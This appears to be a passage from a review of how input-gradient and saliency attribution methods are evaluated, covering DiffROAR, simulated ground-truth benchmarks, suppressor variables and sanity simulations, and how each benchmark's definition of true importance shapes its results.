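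The same limit applies to *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021). Shah, Jain and Netrapalli used a variant called DiffROAR on four image classification tasks to test the common assumption that large gradients mark the features relevant to the task. The assumption often failed for networks with standard training but held reasonably well for adversarially trained ones. This fits Bordt and colleagues' finding that adversarial training brings gradients closer to the directions in which real images vary. These results are evidence about whether gradients identify useful pixels, not about whether they describe the network correctly.

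Simulated data avoid both problems because the researcher knows how each input affects the label, but someone still has to decide which inputs count as relevant. When only the seven causes counted in the DAG data, the gradient and mutual information each found 14.3% of the relevant inputs. When all 81 related inputs counted, the gradient found 9.9% and mutual information 7.0%. Both definitions are valid, since a doctor predicting a disease can use an indirect sign of it, while a researcher looking for a treatment needs a cause.

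Some benchmarks define true importance in a way that favors one family. *AGOP-IxG* trains a network on simulated data with 20 inputs and defines each input's true importance as its deviation from the mean times the slope of the function that generated the data. This is reasonable for testing a method meant to recover input-times-gradient. But for the ripple function f = X_1 + 0.1·sin(50·X_2), the same definition would give X_2 about two-thirds of the credit on average, although X_2 contributes only 6% of the variance. A score that ranked the inputs by their influence over the whole range would therefore do badly against this definition.

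Suppressors cause the reverse problem. The benchmark in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* counts them as unimportant, so a gradient method scores worse for correctly identifying that the network uses them. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar instead use the model's own reasoning as the ground truth. They control that reasoning in simulated image tasks, and still found significant limitations in existing saliency methods. Their result is stronger evidence against those methods as explanations of a network than a low score on labels alone, because it does not assume that the network uses the same features that matter in the data.
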